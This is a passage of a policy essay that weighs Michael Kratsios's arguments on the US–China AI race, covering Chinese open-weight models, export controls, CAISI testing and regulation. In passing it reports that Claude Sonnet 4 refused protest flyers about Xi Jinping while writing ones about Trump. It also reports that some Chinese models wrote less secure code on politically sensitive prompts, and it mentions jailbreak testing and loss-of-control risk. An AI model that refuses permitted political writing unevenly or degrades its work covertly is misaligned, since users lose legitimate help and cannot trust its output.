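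The difference between the two methods may explain the results. A company that builds on top of a Chinese model starts with the Chinese weights and whatever slant is in them. CTGT passed on only the Chinese model's answers, and it designed the new model for financial work, so the training examples may have contained little political content. CTGT tested a single pair of models and did not establish why the censorship disappeared. A company that wants a Chinese model's skill without its politics should probably distill the model rather than build on it, and should test the result whichever method it uses.

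American models may carry traces of foreign censorship too. *Multi-part case study on China's media* (Osmonbekov, 2026) describes two studies of this. Meta's Oversight Board, which reviews the company's decisions on speech, asked ten models to write political criticism. They refused 34% of requests about countries that restrict speech and 14% of those about freer countries. Those averages include DeepSeek, but Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 also refused all five requests for a protest flyer about Xi Jinping, while writing all five about Trump. Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast refused none of the political requests.

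The other study, published in *Nature*, found Chinese state media in a public dataset that developers use to train models. GPT-4o's answers in Chinese were more favourable to Chinese leaders and institutions than its answers in English 84% of the time, and Claude Opus's were 88% of the time. A more favourable answer is not necessarily false, so these results are compatible with the American models' low scores in CAISI's test. Neither study found that Beijing had deliberately manipulated the American companies. The studies suggest that buying American models reduces a government's exposure to Party narratives but doesn't end it.

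### How hard it is to leave a Chinese model

The House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party made the same comparison with Huawei in a joint report of November 2026. In 2012 another House committee had warned about equipment from Huawei and its Chinese competitor ZTE. Small American carriers kept buying it because it was cheap and it worked, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove it. The two chairmen expect AI to be harder to remove, because a company can download a model once, adapt it, rename it and build it into other products, where it is harder to find than a radio on a tower.

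Their best example is Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reports that Anysphere built its flagship model on one of Moonshot's, and that the public learned this only after an independent developer discovered it. Airbnb uses versions of Alibaba's Qwen models for customer support, including an assistant that handles about 80,000 interactions a day. The committees also found that Chinese models made up 41% of the past year's downloads from the leading site for open models.

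But download figures are weak evidence of dependence, partly because a person who downloads a model may never use it. CAISI also measured the "nearly 1,000%" rise it reported in 2025 from January of that year, when few people outside the industry had heard of DeepSeek. Its figures for Kimi K2 imply that OpenAI's gpt-oss had more than twice as many downloads in its first month as R1 had in its own.

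DoorDash, the food delivery company, told the committees that it had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. It estimated that replacing one embedded in a larger system could take up to six months. Most other uses could move to another model almost immediately. Switching therefore takes real work, but much less than rebuilding a phone network. Kratsios was thinking of government ministries, and a tax ministry with few engineers would probably need longer than DoorDash.

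Suppliers also have less power over users of open weights than Huawei has over its customers. A phone network needs spare parts and updates, whereas a model on a ministry's own servers keeps working whatever Beijing decides. Neither Airbnb nor DoorDash had a contract with a Chinese developer or had paid one, according to Bot Mutiny. Beijing could, however, withhold the next model. Lawfare's *Knives Are Out for Open-Weight AI Models* reported in July 2026 that Beijing was apparently considering export restrictions on Chinese AI, including open-weight models. The committees add that some newer licences require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. Because the field moves fast, a country stuck with last year's model would soon be at a disadvantage, though it would have time to switch. A country that had also bought Chinese chips and cloud services would be in a much weaker position,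 so Kratsios's phrase about adversary models on adversary chips describes a more serious danger than the models alone.

The committees' security evidence is mixed. They cite independent researchers who found that some Chinese models wrote less secure code when a prompt mentioned politically sensitive topics. This finding connects a model's politics with its security and deserves more attention, although it does not show that anyone intended the effect. The committees also cite breaches at South Korean banks in which, according to public reports, the attacker used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. This was misuse, and a bank that had never used a Chinese model would have been just as exposed.

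An awkward objection to the dependence argument is that it also applies to American AI. A government that rents an American model over the internet can lose it overnight if the company or Washington cuts off access, while a government that has downloaded a Chinese model can keep it. Kratsios would presumably answer that an ally is much less likely than an adversary to cut off access. That is reasonable, but it depends on trust between governments. A minister who doubts Washington's reliability could accept all of CAISI's findings and still choose a downloaded Chinese model because nobody can switch it off.

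## The argument for speed over restraint

Kratsios never laid out his case for speed as a single argument. He made it in pieces, to senators, reporters and a think-tank audience, and left two of the steps unsaid. Put in order, it goes roughly like this:

1. Whoever leads in AI and a few other technologies will define the future global order. (Stated: Kratsios's Senate testimony, 25 February 2025.)
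2. The American lead has been shrinking. (Stated: Fox News interview, spring 2025, and Senate testimony, 10 September 2025.)
3. Regulation driven by fear slows the leader down. (Stated: CSIS, 30 July 2025.)
4. Restraint at home would not slow China. (Implied. He came closest on 14 January 2026, when he told a House subcommittee that the Chinese were "running ahead just as fast".)
5. Keeping advanced chips from China, and the machines that make them, would slow it. (Stated: Fox News interview, spring 2025.)
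6. Losing the lead is more dangerous than moving fast. (Implied. He never compared the two dangers directly.)

Kratsios asked in comments to Fox News, "How do we speed up innovation here at home and slow down our adversaries?" His answer was "promote and protect", where "promote" meant more research, fewer regulations, trained workers and allies who use American AI, and "protect" meant chip controls.

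The argument relies heavily on its unstated comparison of dangers. Without it, the other five premises show only that speed would help the United States win, and someone who thinks the technology itself is the greater threat could accept them all and still want to slow down.

### His view of risk

At CSIS, Kratsios said the federal government had "a very important responsibility" to test whether AI models could help someone make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons, and that the national laboratories had the experts to do it. But he said the country "cannot allow the evaluation of these risks to be the dominant driving force" of its AI policy, and he accused Biden's officials of being "manically obsessed with existential risk".

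He used "existential risk" there as a label for weapons testing, though the term usually means human extinction or a permanent loss of control. He treats loss of control differently. At the January 2026 hearing, recorded in Lima-Strong's *Transcript* (2026), Representative George Whitesides, a California Democrat, asked about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Kratsios wanted the government to fund research on it, but he thought regulating "hypothetical harms" would hurt the AI economy and might do more harm than good.

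Kratsios's favourite example of policy driven by fear was Biden's 2023 executive order. It required developers to tell the Commerce Department about any model trained with more than 10^26 computing operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Kratsios said a think tank had pulled the threshold "out of thin air" and that more than 33 models had already exceeded it.

Biden's threshold of 10^26 operations was a poor guide to capability. A common rule of thumb estimates training computation at six operations per active parameter per token of training text. For DeepSeek's V3, that is 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, roughly a thirtieth of the threshold. An American company could have trained a model equal to V3 without reporting anything. This example supports Kratsios's point better than his own figure, which looks wrong. Epoch AI, a research group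 that tracks training computation, had counted just over 30 models above 10^25 operations by mid-2025, and he may have confused that level with Biden's threshold, which is ten times higher.

Still, a badly chosen threshold is a reason to choose a better one. The order also required reports; it did not forbid any model.

### What he wants CAISI to do

Kratsios's account of CAISI follows from his view that nobody yet knows how to measure a model properly. He told CSIS that the state of the art in testing for biological risk was "literally having a biologist ask questions to the model". He wanted NIST to develop repeatable methods and share them with the world, so that a bank or hospital could check a model before using it. In September 2025 he told senators that the science of evaluation was "certainly not advanced enough", according to Hendrix. By January he was complaining of an "unfortunate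 overemphasis" on testing a few frontier models, because he expected most businesses to use smaller ones adapted to particular jobs.

This is hard to reconcile with CAISI's evaluations of DeepSeek, which tested frontier models and which officials used to judge Chinese AI. If the science is so immature, Commerce Secretary Lutnick's confident reading of the results was premature.

A reasonable defence is that comparing two models on the same attack is easier than deciding whether either is safe enough. CAISI can find that a jailbreak works far more often on one model than on another without knowing what rate a hospital should tolerate. The political test is harder to defend on Kratsios's own terms. He told the House that "inserting political rhetoric" into NIST's work corrupts it, yet the AI Action Plan he signed has CAISI score models for Chinese Communist Party talking points. He could answer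 that measuring China's propaganda is different from adding political rhetoric, but the people who write the list of talking points still have to make political judgements.

He also wants difficult science from NIST, which the administration has been cutting. Representative Haley Stevens said the 2026 budget would take $325 million and 500 laboratory jobs from NIST, and Representative Suhas Subramanyam said the agency had already fired more than 400 people. Kratsios replied that he wasn't familiar with those firings.

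### Rules, permits and exports

Kratsios wants each agency to regulate AI in its own field. The Food and Drug Administration would regulate AI that diagnoses disease, and the aviation regulator would oversee drones. He regards the European Union's AI Act, which covers the whole technology, as a mistake. He also supports "sandboxes", in which companies test products under relaxed rules, and has endorsed the aims of Senator Ted Cruz's bill to let companies apply for two-year waivers.

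The approach works well for a medical device but less well for a general-purpose model that might speed up its own development or help someone build a bioweapon, because no existing regulator is responsible for those risks.

Kratsios wants federal law to override state AI laws. He argues that 50 sets of rules favour large companies, which can afford the lawyers. In July 2025, the Senate rejected a moratorium on state AI laws by 99 votes to 1. In December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state laws in court and threatened to withhold broadband money. In the same order, he told Kratsios and David Sacks to draft a national standard for Congress, but exempted state laws on child safety, data-centre infrastructure and state governments' own use of AI. Roll Call (2026) reported that Kratsios avoided details when he appeared before the House a month later.

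Representative Zoe Lofgren, the senior Democrat on the House science committee, conceded that some state bills go too far, but objected to stopping states from legislating while Congress passes nothing. Kratsios's point about small companies is a good argument for one national law, but a weaker one for removing the state laws first.

Kratsios wanted exemptions for data centres from lengthy environmental reviews, and said he would judge progress by how long it took to get from a permit application to the start of construction. By January he thought most of the remaining delays came from state and local rules.

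Under the export programme, the policy closest to his own experience, American companies would offer foreign governments a package of chips, models and applications, and two federal lenders, the Export-Import Bank and the Development Finance Corporation, would help finance it. He told the House that most countries need only enough computing power to run models, not to train them, so the packages could be small and fairly cheap. The programme has moved slowly. In September 2025 he said the Commerce Department had 90 days from the July order to ask industry for proposals, which meant late October. Kratsios's *Statement before the Subcommittee on Research and Technology* (2026), dated 14 January, said the request was still coming "soon".

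### Does the leader set the order?

Kratsios's export argument complicates the idea that the country leading in AI shapes the world. If a top-ranked model doesn't matter when nobody uses it, then influence depends on adoption, and the country with the second-best models could win that influence. He told the House that China gives its models away because it is behind and wants users for a "suboptimal" product. He may be right about the motive, but that doesn't make the strategy less effective. He accepted that many governments want open models and hoped American companies would supply more of them.

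Allies also have to trust the supplier, and in June 2026 the US government gave them a reason not to. On 12 June, Lutnick ordered Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, access to its new Mythos and Fable models, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). He lifted the order 18 days later. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) called the administration's approach volatile.

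Saif Khan, a former Commerce Department adviser, expected much of the world to lean towards Chinese open-weight models as a result, at least on the margin, according to Axios' *China's AI progress strains U.S. alliance pitch*. The EU stressed its digital sovereignty. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, said it was "too early to tell". Thirty-five countries had just signed the administration's declaration on AI, but signing commits a government to much less than moving its tax system onto an American model.

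As far as the record shows, Kratsios was not responsible for any of this. S&P Global (2026) reported that the official in charge of export controls told Congress the directive had no interagency review. But the directive closely resembled what Kratsios had condemned five months earlier, when he attacked Biden's "diffusion rule" on chip exports for withholding American technology from allies and leaving the field open to China.

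### Did caution slow America down?

Kratsios has offered little evidence that Biden's order slowed American AI companies. He cites Europe and says the order spread fear through the industry, but in his CSIS talk and his 2025 and 2026 hearings he did not name an American model that it delayed. OpenAI released GPT-4o and o1 while the order was in force, and Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though both companies might have moved faster without it.

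His critics say the administration is also slowing the country down by cancelling research grants. At the September 2025 hearing, Senator Tammy Baldwin, a Wisconsin Democrat, said it had cancelled over $800 million in National Science Foundation grants and $8.9 billion in medical research grants. She said talk of leading in AI meant nothing "if we are cutting the legs out from under our researchers". Later in the hearing, Kratsios called his office "a fierce advocate" for basic research at universities. In January he added that the president's budget proposal had kept AI funding steady while cutting elsewhere.

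That reply assumes that AI research can flourish while the fields around it shrink. Lofgren's *Opening Statement at Hearing on OSTP's FY2027 Research Priorities* (July 2026) cited figures from the Association of American Universities showing that major research universities had accepted 15% fewer applicants to PhD programmes than a year earlier, and 13% fewer Americans. The declines spanned science and engineering, which train many of the people AI companies hire. The damage would take years to appear, so it hardly affects a race that officials measure in months, but it matters a great deal if the contest lasts decades, as talk of a "global order" suggests.

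Representative Suzanne Bonamici, an Oregon Democrat, criticised the race framing for directing attention to infrastructure and deployment and away from people. "We can't lead in AI by building faster and training slower," she told Kratsios. He answered that Trump had signed his order on AI education three months before the Action Plan came out.

### Would American restraint slow China?

Kratsios treats it as obvious that restraining American companies would not slow Chinese ones. He is mostly right about rules that bind only American companies, since the Commerce Department does not regulate DeepSeek. But his argument is weaker if Chinese companies distil American models on an industrial scale, as he alleged in April 2026, because slower American progress would then give them less to copy and slow them somewhat too.

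Kratsios opposes a joint agreement, though one might restrain both countries. He told the House that the administration would "push back against global AI governance" at the United Nations and elsewhere. When China proposed a world AI body based in Shanghai in July 2025, he saw it as an attempt to write the rules for everyone. He may have been right, but refusing to negotiate guarantees that any American restraint will be one-sided, so the premise comes true partly because of his own policy.

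### Selling chips to China

The administration's "promote and protect" approach is contradictory because it allows chip sales to China, the country it is trying to protect the chips from. Two weeks before the CSIS event, the administration had agreed to let Nvidia sell China the H20, a chip designed to comply with earlier limits. Kratsios answered that this was "not a free-for-all", since each sale needed a licence, and that the best chips remained off limits. He also said the real worry was large training runs, not a Chinese app answering users' questions. That remark was about data centres outside China, so it doesn't directly defend the H20 sales.

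By January 2026 he was defending sales of the H200, a much stronger chip. He stressed that Nvidia's newer Blackwell and Rubin chips were still barred, that American customers came first, and that Chinese companies could not buy H200s for data centres abroad. Total exports could not exceed half the volume sold to American customers.

That cap is generous. If Americans bought 100,000 H200s, China could buy 50,000. That would be enough for 24 clusters the size of the one that trained V3, and the chips would be better. In spring 2025 Kratsios had said China should not get high-end chips "that they can use to train models", which include the H200.

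Representative Bill Foster, an Illinois Democrat and physicist, asked whether China could use H200s to design nuclear or biological weapons. Kratsios replied that China already had chips that could do such work. Foster pointed out that "more is better." Kratsios's answer is fair on weapons design, but it doesn't help his wider case, which depends on the number of chips as well as their type.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, had drawn a stricter lesson from DeepSeek in his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*. He argued that export controls mattered more after R1, although many people took the model as proof that the controls had failed. Companies spend the savings from efficient training on smarter models, he reasoned, so whoever has more chips still gets further. He also wanted the H20 banned. His company competes with DeepSeek, so he has an interest in the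 outcome, but he shares most of Kratsios's premises, including the importance of staying ahead. Someone who takes "protect" seriously should find his position more consistent than the administration's.

Policy has since tightened on a point Kratsios raised in July 2025, when he warned that Chinese front companies could train models in foreign data centres and suggested identity checks on customers and monitoring of large training runs. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (November 2026). The Business Times reported the same month, from unnamed sources, that Moonshot expected the gap between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost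 such access entirely. If that is right, it is better evidence that chip controls can slow China than any Kratsios offered in 2025.

### Which danger is greater?

Whitesides thought it "probably irresponsible" to have no plan for systems that improve themselves. When Kratsios answered that regulators shouldn't chase hypothetical harms, Whitesides replied, "We'll see." Later in the hearing, Representative Don Beyer, a Virginia Democrat, warned that "what's theoretical today could be real tomorrow".

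Kratsios wants proof of harm before the government regulates AI, but he acts without such proof to prevent a world order shaped by Chinese AI, which is also a prediction. Acting early on an unproven threat can be sensible, particularly if the damage would be permanent, and that reasoning applies at least as well to losing control of an AI system.

The choice is also less stark than the argument implies, because some precautions take little time. In June 2026 Sacks, who had left his White House post, warned that overregulation could lose the United States a lead of six to nine months, according to Moriarty's *Ex-White House ‘AI czar’ warns US could lose AI race to China* (2026). If the government took 30 days to test each frontier model before release, the lead in released models would shrink by one month in total, however many models were tested, provided developers kept working on the next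 one in the meantime. A rule that stopped training would reduce the lead far more, and Kratsios's worry is a serious objection to such a rule.

### Has he changed his mind?

The administration has moved towards that kind of testing. Fortune (2026) reported that in May 2026 CAISI signed agreements with Google, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate models before release, and said it had completed more than 40 evaluations. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) called this a sharp change from putting speed first. On 2 June Trump ordered agencies to set up a voluntary scheme for early access to the most powerful models, for up to 30 days according to CIO Dive. The White House denied this was oversight, as Daily, Halse and colleagues note in *White House Issues Executive Order on AI Innovation and Security* (2026). The scheme nevertheless concentrates on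 the small group of frontier models that Kratsios thought received too much attention.

CAISI's director, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months, according to Collins's *Trump’s head of AI safety agency just resigned* (2026). *White House orders federal AI-testing unit CAISI to stop publishing model evaluations* (2026), from a little-known outlet called The Standing, reports that officials told CAISI to stop releasing its results while national-security agencies took over the process. If the report is accurate, the order defeats the purpose Kratsios gave CAISI at CSIS, which was to share its methods with the world, and would leave outsiders unable to check official claims about Chinese models.

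Kratsios's position on regulation has not visibly shifted. He has given ground on chips: he first said that China shouldn't have chips it could train models on, and later defended selling it some of them. He also sounds more sober about the American lead. In his *Statement before the Committee on Science, Space, and Technology* (2026), dated 22 July, he wrote that the United States "no longer stands alone as an industrial and scientific superpower", a year after describing "a moment of extreme strength". The statement does not mention China, chips or CAISI, but its subject was the research budget. According to Kuo's *Inside (the Beltway) Scoop* (2026), he still told the committee that the country was in a global competition for technological leadership.
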